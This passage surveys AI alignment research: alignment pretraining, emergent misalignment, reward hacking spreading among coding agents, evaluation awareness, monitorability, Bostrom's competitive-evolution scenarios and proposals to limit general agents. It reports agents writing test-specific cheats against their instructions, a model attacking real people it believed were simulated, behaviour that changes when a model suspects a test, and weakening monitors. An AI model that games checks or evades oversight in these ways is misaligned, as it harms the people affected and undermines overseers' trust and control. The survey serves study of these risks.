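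Such cases appear to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four others, in which Claude models gained access to outside systems during tests. Each time, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The true rate is hard to estimate from these numbers because in many of the transcripts the model probably had no chance to reach a real system. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had also missed the set that contained the fourth incident.

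### What models read about AI

Much of what people write about how AI systems behave describes machines that lie, scheme or refuse to be switched off. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on such material makes it more likely to act that way. They trained four models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments) each. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The AI chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

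The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. For 2,671 questions, the invented documents described similar situations. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect carried over to new cases.

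| What the model read | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, unmatched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones and worked better than removing discussion of AI. With two options per question, random guessing would give 50%, so the first and third models may have had little consistent tendency either way. The fall to 6% on unmatched questions is more impressive, because the model could not have learned those cases from the documents.

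The effect persisted after post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With a prompt that asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training included text about well-behaved AIs. The model whose training included text about badly behaved AIs was also less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make such conduct easier to correct in later training.

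The good examples also worked when they were added late in training. After post-training, models given them throughout pretraining chose badly 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models given them only in the last 1% of training. Adding the examples lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

These results complicate Yudkowsky's distinction between beliefs and preferences. The invented documents described what AI systems do, and reading them changed what the models chose. If a model acts by working out what an assistant would do next, its beliefs about assistants are also partly its preferences. This gives developers an easy way to influence a model's conduct, but that conduct may then depend on what the model has read about itself. The test does not show what would happen in practice, because picking an option from a list is much easier than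 sticking to it through a long task, and these models were too weak for such tasks.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Good examples in pretraining did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues coined this term in 2025 for a failure in which a well-behaved model is trained on unsafe material about one narrow subject and starts to behave badly on many others. Later work found the same effect in realistic post-training. Tice and colleagues say the best current defences come late in training. One of these, inoculation prompting, gives the model an explicit context for the bad behaviour during training, which makes the behaviour less likely to spread.

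The damage is broad but uneven, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They first varied the learning schedule, but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well without becoming worse elsewhere. They then found that a model's internal activity as it processed a test question, recorded before any narrow training, helped to predict how well aligned its answer to that question would be afterwards. Narrow training also shifted the model's internal activity in similar ways on the training prompts and the unrelated test questions.

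The original model already contains some information about which of its good behaviours will break down. Developers might be able to use this to find weak points before releasing a model, though they may not be able to prevent the failures they predict.

Emergent misalignment is worrying because a little training on one subject can undo good conduct on others, and developers constantly retrain models for many purposes. But this spread across subjects also suggests that a model's good conduct is connected, more like a character than a list of separate rules. If bad habits generalise from a few examples, good ones may too, and the fall to 6% on unmatched questions in the pretraining experiment is some evidence of this. Neither experiment shows whether good or bad habits would prevail if a powerful system kept learning from its own work for years.

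### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model can also change its conduct without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether agents would copy one another's cheating. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was faulty, and only code written specially for that test could pass it. The instructions forbade writing such code. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

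Most of the main figures come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of each member's code, labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the rise to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone with this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members without it.

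Among agents who saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The rule was in their instructions, so ignorance of it cannot explain the difference. In their written reasoning, agents often cited the earlier acceptance as a reason to copy the cheat. They may have taken it as a sign that whoever was in charge did not mean the rule seriously. If so, they misunderstood what people wanted, which is less worrying than being indifferent to it.

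But permission explains only part of the cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that saw a cheat, 59 still cheated, even though the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected. Vaid suggests that the record also showed agents a way to pass the faulty test, which every correct solution had failed.

The habit could carry over to a new problem. When a second problem with an empty record followed in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, so most of the effect disappeared.

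Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating among the others rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest cheated 2% of the time. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the cheating rate was 12% after three rounds. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

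Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A lack of skill is unlikely to explain why it didn't cheat, since it identified the problem each time. Vaid notes, however, that in a different study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

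The model that usually obeyed the rule when working alone stopped obeying it when working with other agents, even though it had the same weights and nearly the same instructions. Tests of single agents are therefore a poor guide to how thousands of copies will behave together. Diversity among agents also offers limited protection, because agents that learn from each other's work can come to share a fault that few of them had at first. Opus 5.5 is evidence that this is not inevitable, at least for a small temptation in a programming task.

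### What a low-risk rating can show

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. This rating is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way outside tests, which is uncertain because models often recognise when they are being tested.

According to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the tests.

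If a model suspects that it is being tested, the results could be much weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. If a model passes 1,000 tests without misbehaving and never suspects a test, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. But if it always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspected a test in 950 of the runs, only the other 50 are evidence of its behaviour elsewhere, and the limit rises to about 6%. This assumption is pessimistic, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may not believe that it is, and may behave no differently if it does.

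A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. Mythos 5 attacked real people partly because it had persuaded itself that they were simulated. A model may behave unusually well if it thinks its ethics are being tested, but stop worrying about victims if it thinks it is in a hacking game. Anthropic addresses both cases in its written principles by asking Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and to act as if the consequences may be real.

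Anthropic could measure whether Claude behaves differently when it suspects a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company has published little or nothing on the size or direction of the effect. Anthropic did examine the model's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge model concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But the figure does not show whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made. Researchers could find out by running matched scenarios that differ only in how artificial they look, or by suppressing the internal signs of suspicion and observing how behaviour changes.

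Tests of a finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. For example, a misaligned model might try to corrupt its successor's training. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

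If developers cannot determine from tests what a model values, they have to rely more on watching what it does. They often use a second model to read an agent's actions and written reasoning, and to block harmful steps. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A low-risk rating can therefore be reasonable for a model that people use today, under supervision, for tasks like those in the tests, but it is much weaker evidence about the same model without supervision.

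### From good conduct to great power

One reply to Yudkowsky asked what evidence would change his mind and proposed two observations. The first was a model about as capable as a top human professional at long computer tasks that could pursue goals for months, followed instructions as intended, and let people shut it down or alter it. The second was an economy in which AI did much of the work, including scientific research, and had helped develop nanotechnology advanced enough to copy a strawberry cell by cell, while everyone was still alive.

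These tests are useful because a theory that predicts trouble only at some unspecified higher level of ability is hard to check before the trouble occurs. AI agents in late 2026 have moved some way towards the first test. They usually do what people ask and can finish work that would take a skilled person a day, but that is still far short of several months. Each further year of good conduct on longer tasks should count in favour of Barnett's view and against the idea that models have only learned what to say.

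Evidence that a model behaves well would still come from a system that people can stop. Such a model might behave well because it cares about people, or because bad behaviour would achieve nothing while they are in charge. Greater power would remove the second reason. It would also give the model options that no training example covers, and if value is as fragile as Yudkowsky believes, small errors that are harmless in an assistant could become serious. People have written a great deal about kindness, fairness and the misuse of power, but no one has ever had the power that a superintelligence would have. Nobody therefore knows whether an ordinary person's judgement, the standard Barnett thinks machines can meet, would be good enough to use it.

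## An economy of specialised machine minds under open competition

Today's language models behave well partly because people choose which ones to build, sell and switch off. If machine minds instead owned property, copied themselves and competed freely, those with humane values might be replaced by others that work more cheaply, even if there were many of them. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes how this could remove everything people care about without a sudden catastrophe.

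He is arguing against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution has produced ever more worthwhile forms of life and will continue to do so. That record may owe a lot to luck. If life died out on 999 of every 1,000 planets before anyone could think about its prospects, the only thinkers would be on the remaining planet, and they would see a history of unbroken success. Even if progress was inevitable until now, the same evolutionary pressures could make things worse in the future. Carlsmith, interviewed in ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition* (2025), compares humanity to a middle-sized fish created by its smaller ancestors. The fish can be glad they created it and still refuse to create a big fish that would eat it.

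### Minds that outsource themselves

Bostrom's first scenario begins with uploading, in which technicians scan a brain in thin slices and run a model of its neurons on a computer. Uploads can copy themselves. Later, engineers learn to separate parts of a mind, such as arithmetic or language, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so standards spread, and some modules specialise in translating between them.

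Each upload then faces a series of small commercial decisions. It can stop doing its own arithmetic and rent a module that does it better. It can hire another to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to read its goals and manage its life to meet them. Some uploads choose to keep most of their abilities, but they are less efficient and lose out to competitors. Market competition produces this specialisation without anyone having to adopt it as a policy.

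Each step may serve the upload's goals better than the last, which makes it hard to say where to stop, but by the end there may be no one left for whom those goals matter. Bostrom describes a society richer and more intricate than any today, with no being in it whose welfare counts. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks a mind on silicon matters as much as one made of neurons. He worries about replacement by machines that have no welfare of their own. We already value corporations only because they serve people, and a surgeon who removes a diseased part of a brain does not wrong that part, so an economy made up only of mindless corporations and modules would benefit nobody.

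One objection is that the most efficient bundle of abilities might be about the size of a human mind. A mathematics module may have to fit the language module, and both may have to fit the executive module, so closely that modules from different minds never work well together. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but sees no good reason to count on it. Human minds may be the best design only for brains that cannot copy their parts or send large amounts of data to one another.

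The scenario also requires that consciousness can disappear while ability remains. Carlsmith gives an argument that lends some support to the idea that uploads could be conscious. Suppose you found that your brain was a computer made of gold. A silver computer running the same program would do everything you do, and would conclude that it was conscious by the same steps, because nothing in the program checks the metal. Carlsmith infers that the silver computer would be conscious too, though he is less sure that real brains are computers in this sense. The argument doesn't show that the outsourcers would stay conscious, because outsourcing changes the program.

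Nobody knows whether consciousness makes a system less competitive. If every system that can plan, remember and examine its own thoughts is conscious, competition cannot remove consciousness without also removing abilities that help systems compete. But if consciousness depends on the particular way human brains combine those abilities, it could disappear from an economy without affecting prices or output.

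### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's second scenario the workers stay conscious, but the activities that make life worthwhile no longer give them a competitive advantage. His examples include humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship, parenting and sport. Humans enjoy them because an inclination towards them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Future conditions might instead favour endless, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

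Such lives might not be miserable. *Superintelligence 18*, notes and comments from a reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists reasons why uploads might enjoy constant work. Employers would copy people who like their jobs, and digital workers would not suffer injuries. One commenter added that an upload on a low wage could still live without pain, hunger or cold, in surroundings we would find luxurious. Another replied that minds indifferent to luxury would outcompete the others if luxury distracted them at all. But even a cheerful workforce would lack much of Frankena's list, such as love and adventure.

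The notes also quote Robin Hanson's defence of strange descendants. Foragers often despised the ways of farmers, and farmers those of industrial workers. Hanson asks people who recoil from a future of uploads to act like parents considering whether to disown a child, and first learn what their descendants enjoy, what they take pride in and how they criticise us. This is good advice for the second scenario, where an observer might mistake an unfamiliar pleasure for drudgery, but it offers no comfort about the first, where there is no point of view to study.

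### An evolutionary disequilibrium

Bostrom says that human nature is in an evolutionary disequilibrium because our inclinations do not maximise reproduction in the world we now live in. Evolution gave humans a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which produced plenty of offspring before birth control existed. If people wanted above all to have as many offspring as possible, they would queue to donate sperm and eggs, but few do. If technology and society stayed as they are, he expects that people would slowly come to want children for their own sake, or to dislike contraception. Culture might raise birth rates faster. The Hutterites, a religious community that rejects birth control, had an average of nine children per woman in the data he cites.

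Much of what people enjoy depends on this disequilibrium. Average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, and the population has grown slowly because people want few children and take years to raise them. An upload can copy itself at once, and the copy is already an adult. Suppose uploads doubled in number every week while the economy doubled every ten weeks, which is far faster than any real economy has grown. After ten weeks there would be 1,024 times as many uploads and twice as much total income, so average income would have fallen by a factor of 512. Without limits on copying, incomes would fall until few uploads could afford another copy, and a guaranteed minimum income would soon bankrupt whoever paid it.

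Settling space would not help for long. A civilisation expanding at the speed of light gains resources roughly in proportion to the square of the time elapsed, while an unchecked population grows exponentially.

Rapid change may also be hiding the pressure of competition. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that competition has had little time to select the best institutions for modern technology because the technology keeps changing, so many countries can keep practices that put them at a disadvantage. If technical progress slowed, the most competitive practices would have time to spread everywhere.

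Biological humans need not all become poor. According to the reading group's notes, people who own shares in the machine economy could do very well if they kept their property and did not have too many children.

### The peacock's tail

Disequilibrium does not explain all seemingly useless behaviour. People already did many such things in the Pleistocene, long before birth control, and animals also put on extravagant displays. Biologists explain many of these displays as signals that are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can grow and carry a huge tail, so peahens that prefer huge tails get healthy mates. If art and humour work in the same way, future minds might keep them for the sake of reputation, even in a fiercely competitive economy.

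Bostrom doubts that the need to display one's qualities to others would preserve what humans value. Many displays serve to attract mates, and uploads can reproduce without mates. Future minds may also have easier ways to prove their qualities. A bank judges a customer's wealth by account statements rather than an expensive watch, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would make many other displays pointless. Even a display that survived might have no value in itself. Kwakiutl chiefs in north-western America competed at ceremonies by destroying their own wealth, and young men have shown their courage in gang fights.

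The point about auditors seems the most damaging because it applies to both pleasant and unpleasant displays. It is weaker for qualities that inspection can't reveal, such as whether a new ally will be good company for a thousand years, so a mind might keep telling jokes to show that it has them.

*Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) extends Bostrom's argument from displays and leisure to human nature as a whole. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the materials it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat or infect a cell, so shorter strands that copied faster took over. After 74 generations the strand had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220. Sotala thinks similar constraints preserve human nature, and that technology could remove many of them. People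 cannot currently merge their minds, rewrite their desires or copy their best workers. Once they can, those who give up their human features may outcompete those who do not.

Spiegelman's experiment selected RNA only for copying, while an economy rewards many abilities. The winners in an economy would need to understand physics, plan ahead and build spacecraft, so they would not become as simple as that RNA. Carlsmith makes this point about the winners of a long competition for space, which he expects to be extremely intelligent. He does not find this very reassuring, because complex machinery can still be lifeless. Bostrom's scenarios already assume that complexity keeps growing, but in them, as in Spiegelman's experiment, anything without a use becomes a disadvantage.

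### Losing wealth and losing share

Bostrom uses the term *eudaemonic agents* for beings that remain conscious and spend resources on things worth doing for their own sake. He distinguishes two ways they could be outcompeted. Their rivals might take over their resources until they died out, as usually happens when one organism outcompetes another. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards zero.

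He gives no growth rates, but a simple calculation illustrates the second kind of loss. Suppose eudaemonic agents start with 99% of all wealth and their rivals with 1%, a ratio of 99 to 1. If the rivals' growth rate is higher by g, compounded continuously, the ratio after t years is 99e^(−gt). Each side holds half the wealth when gt = ln 99, or about 4.6. That takes about 460 years if the gap is one percentage point a year, and about 46 years if it is ten. The last column of the table assumes that the eudaemonic agents' wealth grows by 2% a year.

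| Years | Eudaemonic share, gap of 1 point | Eudaemonic share, gap of 10 points | Eudaemonic wealth, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 1 |
| 46 | 98.4% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 97.3% | 0.4% | 7.4 |
| 460 | 50% | almost 0 | about 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | almost 0 | about 485 million |

The eudaemonic agents get richer in every row, even as their share falls towards zero. Someone who compares their lives with ours would call this a success. Bostrom calls it a disaster, because the rivals have used up matter, space and sunlight that could have supported far more worthwhile lives. The outcome produced by the machine that maximised x + 10√y could be judged in the same two ways.

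The trend in the last column also cannot continue forever. Once all resources have owners, one side can grow only by taking from the other or by using what it has more efficiently. Bostrom questions whether a shrinking minority could stop powerful rivals from seizing its property, so its declining share might lead to its extinction.

The gap in growth rates depends partly on how much the eudaemonic agents spend on enjoying life. If everyone earns the same return on investment and the rivals reinvest everything, the gap is that return multiplied by the share of income that eudaemonic agents spend. Spending a fifth of income on music and friendship lowers their annual growth by one percentage point if the return is 5% a year, and by ten points if it is 50%. The same leisure would therefore put them at a greater disadvantage in a faster-growing machine economy.

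### Patience and its limits

The calculation suggests a reply to Bostrom, which is that eudaemonic agents could close the gap by reinvesting everything during the race and enjoying themselves once it was over. Carlsmith discusses a general version of this idea, called the strategy-stealing assumption, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025). A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser can gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they finally make, so neither has a built-in advantage.

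Carlsmith also separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard's labour serves the parents' values. He expects human labour to be hopelessly uncompetitive in the long run, but human values could still direct machines that compete very well. By this reasoning, mindless modules in Bostrom's first scenario could do all the work while conscious beings owned the proceeds. Bostrom partly agrees, since he thinks unconscious robots could be good for eudaemonic agents if they increased total wealth enough. The danger is that the owners lose their property, or give up so much of their minds that nobody remains to enjoy it.

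Strategy stealing can fail, however. Carlsmith's main example involves agents with what he calls locust-like values, who want only to expand and consume as fast as possible. Suppose burning a whole galaxy would get its owner to the next one 1% sooner. Locusts would burn it, and anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something would have to destroy what they valued or fall behind. Two paperclip maximisers could agree not to burn galaxies, because both would gain. Locusts have no reason to agree, because they want to burn them.

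Less exotic rivals could also have an advantage. Some might lie and steal where good agents would refuse. Others might not have to protect frail human bodies, or might not care whether their descendants share their values. How much these advantages matter depends partly on facts about space travel and warfare that nobody yet knows, such as whether a settled galaxy is easy to defend.

Even if there are moral facts that any superintelligence would discover, they would not do much to protect human values. In the interview, Carlsmith imagines a branch of mathematics in which false beliefs made their holders more powerful. Intelligence would push minds towards the truth, but strong enough selection for power could still favour minds that got that branch wrong, or that knew the truth but had little will to act on it. Selection could also favour minds that didn't believe joy matters, or that believed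 it but had little will to act on it.

### What competition selects for

Selection among AI systems has already begun, and researchers disagree about what it favours. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competitive pressure on companies and armed forces will produce agents that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. Heylighen replies that a wish to dominate is typical of creatures shaped by natural selection, whereas people select AI systems for being useful. He expects these systems to be submissive and to flatter their users too much, and he fears they will reinforce unwell people's delusions, as some chatbots have done.

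Heylighen seems right that customers do not knowingly buy software that would try to rule them, but customers and companies can reward deception they fail to notice. Neither of Bostrom's scenarios requires a machine that seeks power. The outsourcing modules do what customers want, and they prevail because they are cheap. Selecting machines for their usefulness to people protects people only while people are the customers. If machines come to own most of the wealth, selection will favour whatever is useful to machines.

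### Changing what competition rewards

Bostrom considers two remedies. The first is to prevent non-eudaemonic agents from appearing. Error-correcting codes could make copies of a mind almost perfectly accurate, so random mutation would be easy to prevent. But minds also change as they learn, grow and exchange parts, and preventing those changes would require a static society, which Bostrom thinks undesirable in itself. Some people alive today would also happily make thousands of copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and he sees no way to remove them from the starting population that is both practical and ethical.

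The other remedy is to change what competition rewards. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise conscious minds, so that outsourcing continued only where it was most productive. In theory, people who valued conscious life could pay for it themselves. Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market might not be enough:

- Rivals may steal from eudaemonic agents, or influence governments to pass laws that favour them.
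- Eudaemonic agents may slowly change their values, or have descendants who do not share them.
- A million people may all want conscious life to continue, but each has little reason to pay for it because one contribution makes no visible difference.

A country could not solve the problem alone. If its taxes reduced its annual growth by one percentage point, the table above would apply to it as it does to an individual, and selection would act again, this time among countries. Its leaders might foresee this and drop the policy long before the country lost out. Assadi compares this to the spread of farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the foragers around them, but the same land could feed more farmers than foragers, so farmers tended to win fights over it. A band that refused to farm could not stop its neighbours from farming.

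Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. It would have no outside competitor to punish it for putting worthwhile lives ahead of output. A democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforced itself would count as a singleton, so it need not be a dictatorship. He thinks it could allow a wide variety of life and experiment, because it could step in later if something went wrong.

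This power would carry risks. Whoever wrote the tax code would have to decide which minds and activities counted as worthwhile. If they left something out, as people tend to when they write values down, there would be no rival country where it could survive. Bostrom also warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Carlsmith is disturbed by how much control it might take to suppress every harmful form of competition. He notes that the most pessimistic observers expect selection to reappear wherever there is variety, so only a kind of totalitarianism at every level of society could end it. Sotala expects even a singleton to fail, and humanity to disappear eventually, but offers little argument for this.

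### Other ways out

Bostrom qualifies this conclusion. Strict property rights might confine the loss to resources that eudaemonic agents never owned. Eudaemonic agents might survive even a general war over resources, because the sides need not divide neatly into eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic. If advanced minds could make permanent commitments and prove them, some eudaemonic agents might secure their safety through a good bargain with the side that eventually won. Bostrom regards this as a wasteful and risky detour, and says the resulting alliance would itself be a kind of singleton.

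If his broad concept of a singleton includes any stable alliance or self-enforcing moral code, his claim that only a singleton could control evolution comes close to saying that someone must be able to enforce the rules everywhere. That requirement is much less alarming than a call for world government, but no easier to meet.

A proposal in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion has the same problem. One reader suggested treating each person and all their copies as a single family, with a fixed number of votes and a guaranteed income, so that reckless copying would impoverish only the family that did it. Another pointed out that frugal, efficient families could still attack or outmanoeuvre the rest, and that a power able to prevent this would itself be a singleton.

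Two of the three conditions that Assadi says could each stop competition from deciding the future are a world government and strong cooperation among independent powers. As an example of cooperation, he cites the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s limited licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, with no outside authority to police them. Future governments might deposit money that they would forfeit if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it. But a jointly built machine would not be easy to trust. In one contest, programmers wrote weapons-inspection software that looked honest to expert judges but secretly cheated.

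The remaining condition is that defence has the advantage over attack, which would make cooperation unnecessary. Some island peoples remained hunter-gatherers because farmers could not reach them by sea. Similarly, eudaemonic agents might compete hard until they held territory that nobody could take, and then live as they pleased. This is the clearest exception to Bostrom's claim because it requires no common authority. Assadi is unsure whether future technology will favour defence, or whether people would give up present consumption for such a distant reward.

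Bostrom does not claim that either of his scenarios will happen. He says there is no strong reason to think they are the default or to think they are not, and he treats what to do now as a separate question even if they are. Assadi offers a way to estimate the risk. If competition determines the future whenever all three conditions fail, the chance that it does so is at least the chance that all three fail. Someone who gave each condition an even chance of failing, given that the earlier ones had failed, would have to put the risk at 12.5% or more, provided humanity had first avoided extinction and a machine takeover. This is the risk of a future that almost nobody would have chosen, and Assadi leaves open how many such futures would be bad.

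## A policy of building specialised tools and not general agents

Bostrom's remedies for open competition would govern machine minds that already own property and copy themselves. Another option is never to build such minds. If developers built superhuman systems only as tools for particular jobs, people would still choose the goals, and nobody would have to give a machine a complete set of human values.

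### Superhuman ability as a set of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, gives a detailed version of this idea, which he calls comprehensive AI services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). A service produces a limited result for some task, using limited resources and time. The set of services becomes comprehensive because one of them develops new ones. Someone with an unfamiliar problem asks for a tool to solve it, and this service trains a new model or combines existing ones. Together the services could do whatever a general agent could, although no single service would have that range. Agents would still be available as one product among many, for jobs that need them, such as driving a car.

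Drexler's standard example is translation. A superhuman translator would need to know a great deal of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, since people write about all of them. But its job ends once it has turned one text into another. If its developers optimise it for both quality and efficiency, it will use its computing power only on the text. The policy restricts a system's goals rather than its knowledge. Bayesian Investor's *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022) explains that software becomes more like an agent as its goals cover more subjects and longer periods.

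Specialised tools could speed up AI research. Drexler expects improvement to come from separate tools that search for better network designs, build tests or design chips, none of which has to change itself. Many writers had instead expected the decisive moment to come when one machine began to rewrite itself. The products of this research can also stay fixed after release. Self-driving cars, for example, send their driving data to a central developer, which trains a better version and tests it before any car receives it.

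### Why bounded goals would be safer

The machine that maximised x + 0.9y destroyed everything of value in its small world because its goal had no end point. A translation system's task ends when the text is translated, so it gains nothing by acquiring more computers or by preventing anyone from switching it off afterwards. Drexler bases this argument on Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, which allows a very intelligent system to have a short-term goal.

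A machine with a bounded task also needs less information about what people value. Nate Soares of MIRI imagined a superintelligence told to cure cancer that might steal resources or kidnap people for its experiments. Drexler replies that no developer would treat cancer research as one task. Different systems would model cells, run experiments and compare rival proposals, while patients, doctors, regulators and legislatures kept their current roles. Nobody would need to define human welfare for a machine. Similarly, Heylighen's shopper doesn't have to list her reasons if she still makes the purchase herself.

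Drexler expects senior leaders to keep their authority over strategy with little competitive disadvantage, even though people are slower than machines. He accepts that machines will take over decisions where speed is critical, such as launching a defensive missile. For strategy, he thinks a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer a person excellent options. American planners have revised their country's nuclear strategy over decades, even though it allows for retaliation within minutes.

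A more serious problem is that limits on a planning service don't necessarily limit the effects of its plans. Wei Dai raised this in the discussion under Rohin Shah's summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Suppose someone asks a planning service how to cure cancer. The service stops once it has delivered the plan, but the plan might kill everyone, and might include steps to deceive anyone who would object. A person who read the plan could reject it, but someone in a hurry might send it unread to other machines. Shah replied that a dangerous aim written into a plan should be easier to find and fix than one hidden inside an agent, but he could not say exactly why. Safety therefore depends on people continuing to read the plans, as well as on the limits of each service.

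### Where three properties meet

Drexler thought that developers would have only weak reasons to build general agents, because the agents would offer so little extra value. Aguirre thinks the reasons are strong, because a machine that can replace workers in every industry is worth an enormous amount to whoever sells it. He therefore wants governments to prevent developers from building such machines.

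Aguirre's test is whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. An auction-bidding program is autonomous but neither general nor especially intelligent. GPT-4 could discuss almost anything but was not autonomous, and he rates it below expert level. AlphaFold is superhuman at one task, predicting the shapes of proteins. A self-driving car can act without supervision but cannot do unrelated work such as accounting. Aguirre thinks society can manage all of these as tools, though he does not consider them harmless. He compares a tool to a chainsaw and a general agent to a pet tiger. The greatest danger comes from combining all three properties, which until recently only humans did.

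The rules he proposes become stricter as a system combines more of the properties:

| Strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on the use |
| Two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Advance approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limits on risk, an off switch nobody can remove, and other controls |
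| Any model above the computing limits | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough for its use. For autonomous systems, Aguirre wants developers to quantify the probability of failure and justify the figure, as aircraft makers do. He hopes they will eventually be able to give mathematical proofs of safety properties, such as that a person can always shut a system down. The plan would therefore permit a general agent, but only with guarantees that nobody can yet give.

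### Limits on computing power

Regulators would struggle to measure generality or intelligence precisely, so Aguirre adds limits on computation, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. He would prohibit any model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP and any system that runs faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would have to report models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP or run at more than 10^18 FLOP per second. When he published the proposal in March 2025, about a hundred of the newest chips, worth some $5 million, could reach the reporting threshold for speed.

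Aguirre estimated that the leading models at the time had used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in training, so the training limit left room for models that used at least ten times as much. The speed limit is harder to interpret because it could be generous for one design and tight for another. By his figures, a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to read and write at human speed, so the limit would let it run at least 10,000 times faster than a person. But OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, needed around 10^20 FLOP per second to solve certain puzzles as fast as people do.

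The count would include computing used to prepare a model's training data, so a company could not avoid the limit by training a huge model and then using its answers to train a small one.

Enforcement would rely on the chips. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the chips. Each chip could hold a secret cryptographic key and work only with permission from an outside "governor", which might be the manufacturer or a public body. The governor could license a fixed amount of computing at a time and stop a model by refusing to renew the licence. It could also check a chip's location by timing its replies. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. Aguirre suggests that the United States start with a pause on larger training runs and a register,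 then negotiate a treaty with China and other chip-making countries, with compliance verified by an agency like the one that inspects nuclear programmes.

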